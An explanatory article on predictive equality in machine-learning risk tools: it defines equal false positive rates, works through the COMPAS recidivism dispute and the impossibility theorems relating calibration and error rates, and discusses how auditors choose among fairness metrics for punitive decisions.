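# Predictive equality: equal false positive rates in punitive machine-learning decisions, and what they cost in accuracy

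## What does predictive equality require?

Predictive equality is a fairness criterion for systems that flag people, usually with the help of a machine-learning model that predicts who will do something harmful. It requires that people who would have done nothing wrong face the same risk of being flagged, whichever group they belong to. An example of a mistaken flag is a high-risk label that a risk-assessment program gives to a defendant awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, who then commits no further crime. The defendant is treated more harshly in court because of the label.

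In Broward County, false positive rates differed by race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, recount an analysis of the county's records which found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white ones to be labeled risky by the COMPAS program. The finding started a long dispute over COMPAS. People mostly invoke predictive equality when being flagged harms the person. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, recommend it in particular for face recognition in criminal investigations, where a false match puts an innocent person under suspicion.

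### From a score to a flag

In most of these systems, a model first gives each person a risk score. COMPAS, for example, rates defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores at or above it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that moving the threshold involves a trade-off. A lower threshold flags more of the people the system is looking for, but also more innocent people. People often disagree about where to set it. The journalists who analysed COMPAS counted scores above 4 as high risk, while Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, mentions critics who thought 7 was a better cutoff.

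Once a threshold is set, every case falls into one of four cells. A person is truly positive if they have the trait, or would do the act, that the system looks for.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN), a missed case | True negative (TN) |

The usual rates are all fractions built from these four counts. What separates them is mostly the denominator.

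| Rate | Formula | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Everyone truly negative |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Everyone truly positive |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Everyone flagged |
| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | FP / (TP + FP) | Everyone flagged |
| False positive share | FP / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | The whole group |
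| Base rate | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | The whole group |

Suppose a group of 1,000 people contains 600 who are innocent, and a system flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly. Those 120 mistakes are 20% of the innocent, 40% of the flagged and 12% of the group. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as "the error rate". The false positive rate, 20%, matters to an innocent person because it is the chance that an innocent person is flagged. The false discovery rate, 40%, matters to an official with a list of flagged names because it is the share of those names that are mistakes. Every innocent person counts in the denominator of the false positive rate, whatever the system decides, but only those it flags count in the denominator of the false discovery rate.

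A group's base rate, the share of its members who are truly positive, does not depend on the threshold. Base rates often differ between groups, at least in the recorded data. In the Broward dataset that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Calibration is a property of the score itself, so it needs no threshold. A score is calibrated if people with the same score turn out to be truly positive equally often in every group. With s(X) for the score, g(X) for the group and Y = 1 for a truly positive person, Corbett-Davies and colleagues write this as

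Pr(Y = 1 | s(X), g(X)) = Pr(Y = 1 | s(X)).

Calibration requires that people with the same score, such as a 7, be equally likely to be truly positive whatever group they belong to. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met this condition for black and white defendants. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the share of people who are truly positive, so that among people scored at 60%, 60 in 100 are.

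### The definition and its names

Corbett-Davies and colleagues state predictive equality for pretrial detention. They write d(x) for the probability that a decision rule detains a person with visible attributes x, such as age and criminal history. Y is 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 for one who would not. The criterion is then

E[d(X) | Y = 0, g(X)] = E[d(X) | Y = 0].

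The left side is the average of d among the people in one group who would not have committed a violent crime. Under an ordinary rule, which either detains a person or does not, that average is the share of them whom the rule detains, which is the group's false positive rate. Fractional values of d allow for rules that include a lottery. The right side is the same rate for all groups pooled, so if the equation holds for every group, all the groups have equal rates. Y describes what a defendant would do if released, which nobody can observe for a defendant who stays in jail.

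Predictive equality does not limit how high the false positive rate can be, so a rule that flags nobody meets it at 0% and a rule that flags everybody meets it at 100%. It also does not require predictions to be better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants, where "positive" means expected to repay. The bank wrongly selects 1,200 of the 4,000 experienced workers who would not repay and 540 of the 1,800 young workers who would not, which satisfies predictive equality because the rate is 30% in both groups. It also selects exactly 30% of those who would repay, so its selection is no better than drawing lots.

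A flawless predictor satisfies predictive equality even if the groups' base rates differ, because its false positive rate is zero in every group. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage of criteria that depend on true outcomes. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires flagging the same share of each group regardless of true outcomes, so a flawless predictor violates it whenever the base rates differ.

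Predictive equality does not depend on missed cases. In a toy hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the model satisfies the criterion because it wrongly picks half of the unsuitable men and half of the unsuitable women, yet it picks 60% of the suitable men and only 33% of the suitable women.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues named predictive equality, but the condition was already part of *equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues had proposed. Equalized odds requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group. This means equal false positive rates, which is predictive equality, and equal false negative rates, which Hardt and colleagues call *equal opportunity*. Chouldechova calls the pair *error rate balance*, and *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) lists predictive equality as "false positive error rate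 balance". In the software library Fairlearn, it appears as "false positive rate parity".

*Predictive parity* is something else, in spite of the name. It usually means equal PPV: among the people flagged, the same share is truly positive in every group. Some authors use the term for calibration instead, which is why Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid it. The two criteria can easily give opposite verdicts on one model. Verma and Rubin trained a standard classifier on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. PPV was 0.73 for the men and 0.74 for the women, so they judged that predictive parity held. The false positive rates were 0.70 and 0.55, and predictive equality failed. (Positive meant good credit in their study, so the false positives were lucky ones: men with bad credit got an undeserved good rating more often than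 women with bad credit did.)

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe predictive equality as equal accuracy across groups, "as measured by false positive rate". This differs from equal overall accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are right. Two groups can have the same overall accuracy but very different false positive rates. In an example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a model classifies five of eight women and five of eight men correctly. All its errors about the women are missed cases and all its errors about the men are false positives, so the false positive rate is 0% for women and 50% for men.

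### Reporting a gap

Real false positive rates almost never match exactly, so applying the criterion requires a measure of how far apart they are. Two common measures are the difference between the rates and their ratio, which can give very different impressions. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rates of 0.02 and 0.01. The difference is one percentage point, which seems negligible, but the ratio is two, meaning that innocent people in one group are twice as likely to be flagged.

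The two measures are linked. If the relative gap is one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, then

relative gap = difference / larger rate.

Since the larger rate is at most 1, the relative gap is never smaller than the difference. Capping the relative gap therefore caps the difference, but a small difference is compatible with almost any relative gap. This is a large part of why Yeh and colleagues prefer the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to. Habit seems to explain much of the difference measure's popularity. When they asked five teams who had used it, all five said they had followed earlier papers.

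Still, the difference between the rates reflects how many people are affected, which the ratio does not. With 1,000 innocent people in each group, rates of 2% and 1% mean ten more wrongful flags in the worse-off group, and so do rates of 41% and 40%. But the ratio is 2 in the first case and about 1.03 in the second. The ratio also becomes unstable when the lower rate is based on only a few cases. It is probably safest to publish the rates themselves, so that readers can calculate either measure.

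Some audits allow groups' false positive rates to differ within a set tolerance. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents an open-source audit toolkit that divides each group's false positive rate by that of a reference group, which might be the largest group, the one with the lowest rate or a historically favoured one. The user sets how far this ratio may be from 1. Under the "80% rule", which the paper gives as an example, any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes.

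The 80% figure comes from American employment law, which applies it to selection rates, not error rates. The test in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) is whether any race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns that the rule has no validity outside employment law, so an auditor who allows false positive rates to differ by a fifth needs another argument for that number. The rule's standing within employment law is also in doubt, because a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 concluded that the guidelines containing it are unlawful. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission that enforces employment discrimination law has sent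 a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review.

### Two groups under one threshold

In an invented example, a model sorts two groups of 1,000 people each into three risk bands, 60%, 40% and 10%. The model is strictly calibrated, meaning that in both groups exactly those shares of each band are truly positive. The two groups are spread differently across the bands.

| Risk band | Group A | of whom truly positive | Group B | of whom truly positive |
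|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 30 | 18 |
| 40% | 500 | 200 | 250 | 100 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 720 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 190 |

The system flags anyone whose risk is 50% or more, which means the top band and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 30 |
| True positives | 180 | 18 |
| False positives | 120 | 12 |
| Missed cases (false negatives) | 220 | 172 |
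| True negatives | 480 | 798 |
| Base rate | 40% | 19% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 120 / 600 = 20% | 12 / 810 = 1.5% |
| False negative rate | 220 / 400 = 55% | 172 / 190 = 90.5% |
| False positive share | 12% | 1.2% |

Predictive parity holds, since a flag is right 60% of the time in either group, but predictive equality fails badly. An innocent member of group A has a one in five chance of being flagged, compared with about one in 68 for an innocent member of group B. The difference is 18.5 percentage points and the ratio about 13.5, far outside any 80% tolerance. The false negative rates are unequal in the opposite direction, as the system misses just over half of the truly positive people in group A and nine in ten of those in group B. These gaps arise even though the threshold was 50% for everyone and a score of 60% meant the same thing in both groups.

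## Why does one threshold give groups different false positive rates, and why do fairness tests conflict?

Groups A and B are invented, but real court records show the same pattern. The flags are about equally reliable in both groups, while the false positive rates are far apart. The argument over those records began in 2016 and led to the theorems about conflicting fairness tests.

### The dispute over COMPAS

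*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with their criminal records over the next two years. It opened with two cases. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanors, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter from the street and then dropped them. COMPAS rated her 8 out of 10, and two years later she had no new charges. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had been to prison for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools from a hardware store. COMPAS rated him 3, and he was later sentenced to eight years in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

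Two cases prove little, so the charge rests mainly on the full counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. That analysis treats a defendant as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, and as an actual positive if they were arrested again within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
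| Flagged, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate for black defendants is 1.9 times the rate for white defendants, which is nearly twice, not "more than twice" as Corbett-Davies and colleagues write. Moving the cutoff does not remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the difference shrank but the ratio grew.

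Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied mainly that false positive and false negative rates are the wrong thing to compare, and that a fair tool should have equal predictive values, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018). COMPAS does well by that standard. Among defendants it flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, and Chouldechova found that predictive parity held roughly at every cutoff from 4 upwards. The remaining differences run against the charge of bias, because black defendants had the higher recorded risk whether or not they were flagged. Among those not flagged, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest.

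Northpointe also accused the journalists of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied this, saying that the analysis had accounted for the difference in recidivism. The original analysis included a regression that held constant age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend, and black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because COMPAS uses many more factors than the regression did. If the omitted factors predict new arrests and differ by race, even a perfectly calibrated score would rate black defendants higher than white defendants who match them on the factors in the regression.

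*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which put the overall recidivism rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The extra reoffenders distort the base rate and PPV but hardly affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

ProPublica and Northpointe both made sound claims about the same table. ProPublica measured how often defendants who did not reoffend were labeled higher-risk, while Northpointe measured how often defendants labeled higher-risk did reoffend. These two rates are mathematically related.

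### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The truly positive number Np, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so

TP = N × p × (1 − FNR).

PPV fixes how many false positives come with each true positive. If 60% of flags are right, there are 40 wrong ones for every 60 right ones. In general

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of innocent people, N(1 − p). Substituting the two lines above gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

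FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

It holds for any system that makes at least one correct flag, whatever the model and whoever chose the threshold.

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.450 | 20.0% |
| Group B | 0.235 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 1.5% |
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

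In Broward County, the base-rate term is 1.63 times as large for black defendants as for white defendants. Black defendants' higher detection rate multiplies that ratio by 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV multiplies it by 0.85. The product is 1.9, which matches the observed ratio of the two groups' false positive rates.

Suppose two groups have different base rates but the same PPV. The first term then differs between the groups, but the middle term does not, so either the false positive rates or the false negative rates must differ. Chouldechova showed that a system therefore cannot have equal PPV, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once when base rates are unequal. She concluded that the imbalance in COMPAS was not a coincidence and must persist at any cutoff where predictive parity holds.

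Predictive equality and predictive parity can still both hold if false negative rates are allowed to differ. With PPV at 60% in both groups A and B, equal false positive rates would require the system to flag truly positive members of group B 2.8 times as often as those of group A. Few people would call that fair to group B's guilty or to group A's victims.

Predictive equality alone is even easier to achieve. If the threshold for group B drops from 50% to 40%, the system flags 280 of its members, 162 of them wrongly. That gives a false positive rate of 162 out of 810, or 20%, the same as group A's. But the groups then differ on other fairness measures. PPV is 60% in group A and 42% in group B, and the false negative rates are 55% and 38%.

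Chouldechova's result does not hold when base rates are equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when they are unequal, all three quantities can match only if the system makes no correct flags or no false ones. A system that makes no false flags need not be a perfect predictor. If it flags only people who are certain to be positive, and catches 30% of the truly positive in each group, its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Something like this may be possible where some cases can be proven, such as duplicate benefit claims, but no such proof is available when forecasting whether a defendant will commit a crime.

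### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags, so it depends on a threshold. A related theorem applies to the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for three properties:

- Strict calibration within each group: scores match actual frequencies.
- Balance for the negative class: innocent people have the same average score in both groups.
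- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can have all three only if every case can be predicted with certainty or the groups have equal base rates. This holds even if the designer knows the true risk for each combination of attributes and can sort people into bins in any way, including by lottery. The result therefore applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to an algorithm's.

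The reasoning fits in a few lines. Let u be the average score of truly positive people and v that of innocent people, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

p × u + (1 − p) × v = p, which rearranges to v = p × (1 − u + v).

Both groups share the same u and v but have different values of p, so the equation can hold for both only if 1 − u + v is zero. Then v is 0 and u is 1, meaning that every innocent person scores 0% and every truly positive person scores 100%. The scores in groups A and B are calibrated but far from that. Innocent people average 35% in group A and 16% in group B, and truly positive people average 47.5% and 31%, respectively.

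Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Smola and Smola quantify this. For a calibrated score, the average distance between score and outcome is at most the gap in class averages divided by the gap in base rates. The base-rate gap in Broward County is 12 percentage points. For the class averages there to match within one point, the score would have to be within about 8 points, on average, of the actual outcome, which is always 0% or 100%. A tool whose flags are wrong nearly four times in ten is far less accurate than that.

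Balance for the negative class is a condition on average scores, so it differs from equal false positive rates. Calibrated scores are compatible with predictive equality, as the example with a lower threshold for group B showed, because moving a threshold changes decisions without changing the scores.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these theorems. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* presented them as the most far-reaching critique yet of the fairness of risk scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel see them mainly as showing a conflict between fairness criteria that were already problematic. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a way to resolve such conflicts. Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

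### Equal average risk, different tails

One threshold can give groups different false positive rates even when their base rates are equal. In another invented example, groups C and D each have 1,000 members and a base rate of 40%. The scores are strictly calibrated, and the system flags everyone who scores 50% or above.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk | 100 | 400 |
| People at 40% risk | 800 | 200 |
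| People at 20% risk | 100 | 400 |
| Truly positive | 400 | 400 |
| False positives | 40 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 40 / 600 = 6.7% | 160 / 600 = 26.7% |

Although the groups have the same base rate, threshold and PPV, an innocent member of group D is four times as likely to be flagged, because more of group D lies in the upper tail of the risk distribution. Equal base rates allow the groups' false positive rates to match but don't guarantee that they will.

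Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A test for a double standard compares people close to the threshold, or margin, to see whether the system flags members of one group at a risk at which it would release members of the other. A false positive rate instead averages over everybody above and below the threshold, including people far from it, so it depends on the shape of the whole risk distribution. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a higher rate in one group may therefore mean either that the group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or only that more of its members are at high risk.

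The spread of a group's risk estimates depends partly on how informative the data are. With uninformative data, the estimates cluster around the group's average, as in group C. With more informative data, they spread out towards 0% and 100%. Work by Corbett-Davies and Goel is evidence against the common view that the gap in Broward County arose because COMPAS had poorer information about black defendants. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime, using all the features in the county's data. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. The recorded base rates were 21% for black defendants and 12%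 for white defendants.

This defence of a single threshold assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one, but arrests are an imperfect record of crime. It also assumes that the same score means the same risk in each group, which was not true of women and men under COMPAS. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time, a gap equivalent to roughly two points on the scale. A common cutoff at 7 therefore holds women to a harsher standard. Infra-marginality does not justify this, because women and men at the cutoff differ in risk. An auditor who finds unequal false positive rates should check calibration before attributing them to the shape of the risk distributions.

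### Two ways to lower the rate without helping anyone

The false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, so it falls when more low-risk people enter the group. Suppose that 400 people with a 10% risk join group A. Of these, 360 are innocent, and the system flags none of the 400. The system treats nobody differently and still flags the same 300 people, 120 of them by mistake. But the false positive rate drops from 20% (120 / 600) to 12.5% (120 / 960).

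In a hypothetical example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against black people. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so courts release them before trial, and the measured false positive rate for black defendants falls. Yet the policy has arguably harmed black people, many of whom now face a criminal case they would not otherwise have had. A change in the rate from one year to the next, or a difference between two cities, may likewise come from who enters the system. Auditors will therefore find a published rate hard to interpret without the distribution of risk among defendants.

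Worse predictions can also bring the groups' false positive rates close together. Suppose the model can no longer distinguish 280 of the people in group A's 60% band from the 500 people in its 40% band, so it gives all 780 their average, 47%. The score is still perfectly calibrated, but 47% is under the threshold, so the model flags only the 20 people still at 60%. Eight of those flags are wrong, which makes the false positive rate 1.3%, close to group B's 1.5%. But the model now misses 388 of group A's 400 truly positive members, whereas the better model missed 220.

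Corbett-Davies and Goel ran the same experiment on the Broward data, with a detention threshold of 25%. They merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gave everyone in a merged set its average risk. The false positive rates of black and white defendants became equal once the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Which black defendants this rule detains therefore depends largely on chance rather than on how dangerous they are.

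Blurring the scores lowers the false positive rate only when the group's average risk is below the threshold, as it was in both examples. When the average is above the threshold, blurring pushes more people over it and raises the rate. Improving the predictions far enough also brings the rate down again, to zero in the limit. Hardt and colleagues argued in their equalized-odds paper that requiring equal error rates gives designers a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors. That is true if designers are willing to pay for the data. But a designer who only has to show equal false positive rates may find it cheaper to throw information away, so an audit should also check missed cases and AUC.

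### What the theory of 2026 adds

The older theorems establish that perfection on every test is impossible. They give less help with the ordinary situation, in which a system fails several tests by various amounts. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for that case. It applies to any yes-or-no outcome and any score that is strictly calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within groups:

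calibration gaps + gaps in average score = MSE × [Pr(A | Y = 1) − Pr(A | Y = 0)].

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between score and outcome. The bracket is group A's share of the truly positive minus its share of the innocent. The left side contains the quantities that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to be zero, each weighted more heavily where there are many people and where both groups are present. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget".

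In the invented population of groups A and B, the MSE is 0.171. Group A makes up 68% of the truly positive and 43% of the innocent. The budget is the MSE times the difference between those shares, 0.171 × 0.252, or about 0.043. Because the calibration gaps are zero, the whole budget has to appear as gaps between the groups' average scores. About three quarters of it comes from the gap among innocent people. A designer could shrink that gap without changing the model's accuracy, but only by increasing the gap among the truly positive or by giving up calibration within groups.

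Another version applies to flags and uses the gaps in PPV, in the share of unflagged people who are truly positive, and in the two error rates. In ProPublica's counts, about a third of the budget comes from the gap in false positive rates, a quarter from the gap in false negative rates, and the remaining 44% from the two predictive-value gaps. Northpointe's own standard was therefore met only roughly.

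Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS data with four kinds of model. As the models used more features, their error fell and the budget fell with it, close to the predicted line. Standard methods for making models fairer tended to reduce one gap while widening another, and because they also made predictions worse, the total grew. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in this kind of task.

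A smaller budget means a smaller net sum of several gaps, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in false positive rates, because the terms on the left can be positive or negative and can cancel. Someone worried about wrongful detention may care most about the false positive rate. Groups C and D have equal base rates, so their budget is exactly zero, yet their false positive rates are 6.7% and 26.7%. Innocent people in group D have slightly lower scores on average than those in group C (35% against 39%), while truly positive people in group D have higher ones, and the two differences offset each other.

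*The Pokémon Theorem* is named after a more general result, that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. Smola and Smola treat each criterion as a comparison of some average between the groups. If the groups' data differ at all, even a model that passes every comparison on the list will show a difference on some other comparison. "Fair" here means that no difference of any kind remains, which is a very demanding standard, and Smola and Smola concede that whether a particular difference matters depends on the application. The paper's bound on error is more useful to practitioners.

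The bound applies to systems with equalized odds, where both error rates match across groups. Write TPR for 1 − FNR. Each group's flagging rate is then

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR),

and only p differs between groups. So the gap in flagging rates equals the gap in base rates times the distance between TPR and FPR, which measures how well the system tells the guilty from the innocent. A small gap in flagging rates therefore means a system that discriminates poorly between them. With p now standing for the base rate of both groups together, the share of wrong decisions is at least

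min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − gap in flagging rates / gap in base rates).

For groups A and B, p is 29.5% and the base rates are 21 points apart. If a system with equal error rates flags the two groups at rates 10 points apart, it gets at least 15% of its decisions wrong. If it flags them at the same rate, it gets at least 29.5% wrong, which is no better than flagging nobody. A system with equal error rates and good accuracy therefore has to flag the higher-risk group considerably more often.

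This loss is a minimum, and real systems will usually do worse. Smola and Smola computed the most informative rule (the one with the highest TPR − FPR) that had equal error rates on COMPAS and two sets of income data, each split ten different ways. In all 30 cases, the rule's TPR − FPR matched the best a single threshold could achieve for the group that was harder to predict. The loss fell entirely on the group that was easier to predict, and decisions about its members were less accurate than they could have been.

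Predictive equality on its own is not subject to this bound, because it lets false negative rates differ between groups. It still reduces accuracy wherever it requires separate thresholds, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that the loss can be large in Broward County.

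## When is a decision punitive, and which error should then be compared?

An auditor who can't expect every error measure to match across groups has to decide which ones matter most. One widely copied rule, from Aequitas, the audit toolkit with the adjustable tolerance, starts with how a flag affects the person flagged.

Saleiro and colleagues consider public agencies that rank people by risk and have only enough staff to act on those at the top of the list. They call the action *assistive* if it helps the person, as housing assistance helps someone at risk of homelessness. They call it *punitive* if it hurts the person, and their example is a housing inspection that can end in fines and repair costs. Auditors should compare false positives across groups when the action is punitive, because a false positive then hurts someone who gave no cause for it. They should compare false negatives when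 the action is assistive, because unneeded help does little harm, but a missed case leaves someone without help they needed.

Saleiro and colleagues also recommend focusing on false positives when an intervention is very expensive. That protects the budget but has little to do with fairness to the person flagged. An expensive treatment programme still helps the people it selects, so the people with reason to complain are those it leaves out.

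### The fairness tree

Data scientists and policymakers who tried the toolkit before its release complained that it offered many metrics and no guidance on choosing between them. Saleiro and colleagues then designed a "fairness tree" together with policymakers. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) reproduces it. On the way to a punitive decision, the user answers four questions:

1. Is the concern who gets selected, or who suffers the system's errors? Concern about selection leads to demographic parity or to equal numbers from each group.
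2. Do you trust the labels, meaning the recorded outcomes? A "no" leads to counterfactual fairness, which asks whether the decision would change if the person's group were different.
3. Is the intervention punitive or assistive?
4. Whose treatment concerns you most?

For punitive decisions, the last question has three possible answers, which the handbook illustrates with bail.

| Whose treatment | The question for bail | Measure |
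|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whatever their actual outcome | How likely is a member of this group to be wrongly denied bail? | False positive share |
| People who receive the intervention | Of those denied bail, how many are innocent? | False discovery rate |
| People who did not warrant it | Of those who should get bail, how many are denied it? | False positive rate |

Predictive equality is the last row. Someone who distrusts arrest records would leave the tree earlier, at the question about labels, even though bail is the illustration for the predictive equality branch. In criminal justice the label is usually a new arrest or booking, which *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes as a highly imperfect proxy for crime, although the handbook says that the labels in most datasets are trustworthy. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend statistical parity where heavier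 policing has distorted the labels, and their example is COMPAS.

### Three ways to count wrongful flags

"Compare false positives" is not yet a test, because the three measures can disagree. In groups A and B, with the threshold at 50% for everyone, they give these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 120 / 600 = 20% | 12 / 810 = 1.5% | 13.5 |
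| False discovery rate | 120 / 300 = 40% | 12 / 30 = 40% | 1 |
| False positive share | 120 / 1,000 = 12% | 12 / 1,000 = 1.2% | 10 |

The false discovery rate is equal across groups, but the other two measures each differ by a factor of ten or more.

The false positive rate and the false positive share agree here that group A is worse off, but they call for different remedies. Both are tied to the false discovery rate through the number of false positives. With p for the group's base rate,

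false positive share = FPR × (1 − p) = false discovery rate × share of the group flagged.

Suppose the rule for group A stays as it is and the designer flags more of group B until the two groups match on one of the measures. Lowering group B's threshold to 40% equalises the false positive rate. To equalise the false positive share instead, the system could flag everyone in group B's top band and 180 of the 250 people in its 40% band, chosen by lottery.

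| | FPR | False discovery rate | False positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 50% | 20% | 40% | 12% |
| Group B, threshold 50% | 1.5% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Group B, threshold 40% | 20% | 58% | 16.2% |
| Group B, with lottery | 14.8% | 57% | 12% |

Equal false positive shares thus leave an innocent member of group A about a third more likely to be flagged than an innocent member of group B, because the same number of mistakes falls on fewer innocent people. This seems a serious drawback if the aim is to protect the innocent, since their risk then depends on how many guilty people are in their group.

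The other two measures are easy to confuse when described in words. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) compares the difference between them to the difference between the proportion of people in jail who are innocent and the proportion of innocent people who are in jail.

The same disagreement appears in the COMPAS data. Black defendants' false positive rate is 1.9 times that of white defendants, and their false positive share is 1.5 times as high (22% against 14%), but their false discovery rate is 0.91 times that of white defendants. The worked example in Aequitas' *Bias and Fairness* applies the 80% rule, so the toolkit marks COMPAS as fair to black defendants on false discovery rate and unfair on false positive rate. Men and women had the same false positive rate, 32%, so predictive equality held between them even though women reoffended less often than men with the same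 score. Equal false positive rates therefore do not rule out a harsher standard for one group.

Sometimes the available data determine the choice. City of Amsterdam points out that the false discovery rate requires outcomes only for flagged people, which an agency learns if it investigates every flag. The agency can also calculate this rate for human caseworkers and compare them with the model. The false positive rate requires an estimate of how many unflagged people are innocent, which is harder to get. These are good reasons to report the false discovery rate, but they don't make it a substitute for the false positive rate. Amsterdam later had to choose among the three measures for its own welfare-fraud model.

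### Refused accounts, face matches and dismissals

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, treat a bank's refusal to open an account as punitive, although it isn't punishment in the ordinary sense. They studied applications at a large retail bank, where a model flags suspected fraud and the bank blocks the flagged applications. A false positive is a legitimate customer who doesn't get an account. They chose the ratio of false positive rates as their fairness measure because it suits a punitive setting, though they called it "by no means perfect".

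The case is punitive because the flag leaves the person worse off than no flag would have, whether or not anyone means to punish. The bank could also be described as selecting good customers, which sounds assistive. Wrongly refusing a legitimate applicant would then count as a false negative, and the rule for assistive decisions would compare false negative rates. Under either description, the figure compared is the share of legitimate applicants whom the bank turns away. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics*, the documentation for a software toolkit, calls a model that picks job applicants for interview assistive and one that picks out high-risk loan applicants punitive. In both cases, the error to compare is a deserving applicant missing out.

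About 1% of the bank's applications were fraudulent, and Pombal and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 5%, the limit banks usually set to avoid losing customers. Out of 100,000 applications, that means up to 4,950 wrongful flags and at most 1,000 correct ones, so at least 83% of flags would be wrong if the model reached the limit. When fraud is this rare, the false positive rate (5%) and the false positive share (4.95% of all applications) are almost the same, so it hardly matters which one an auditor compares. The choice matters much more in places like Broward County, where about half of one group was arrested again.

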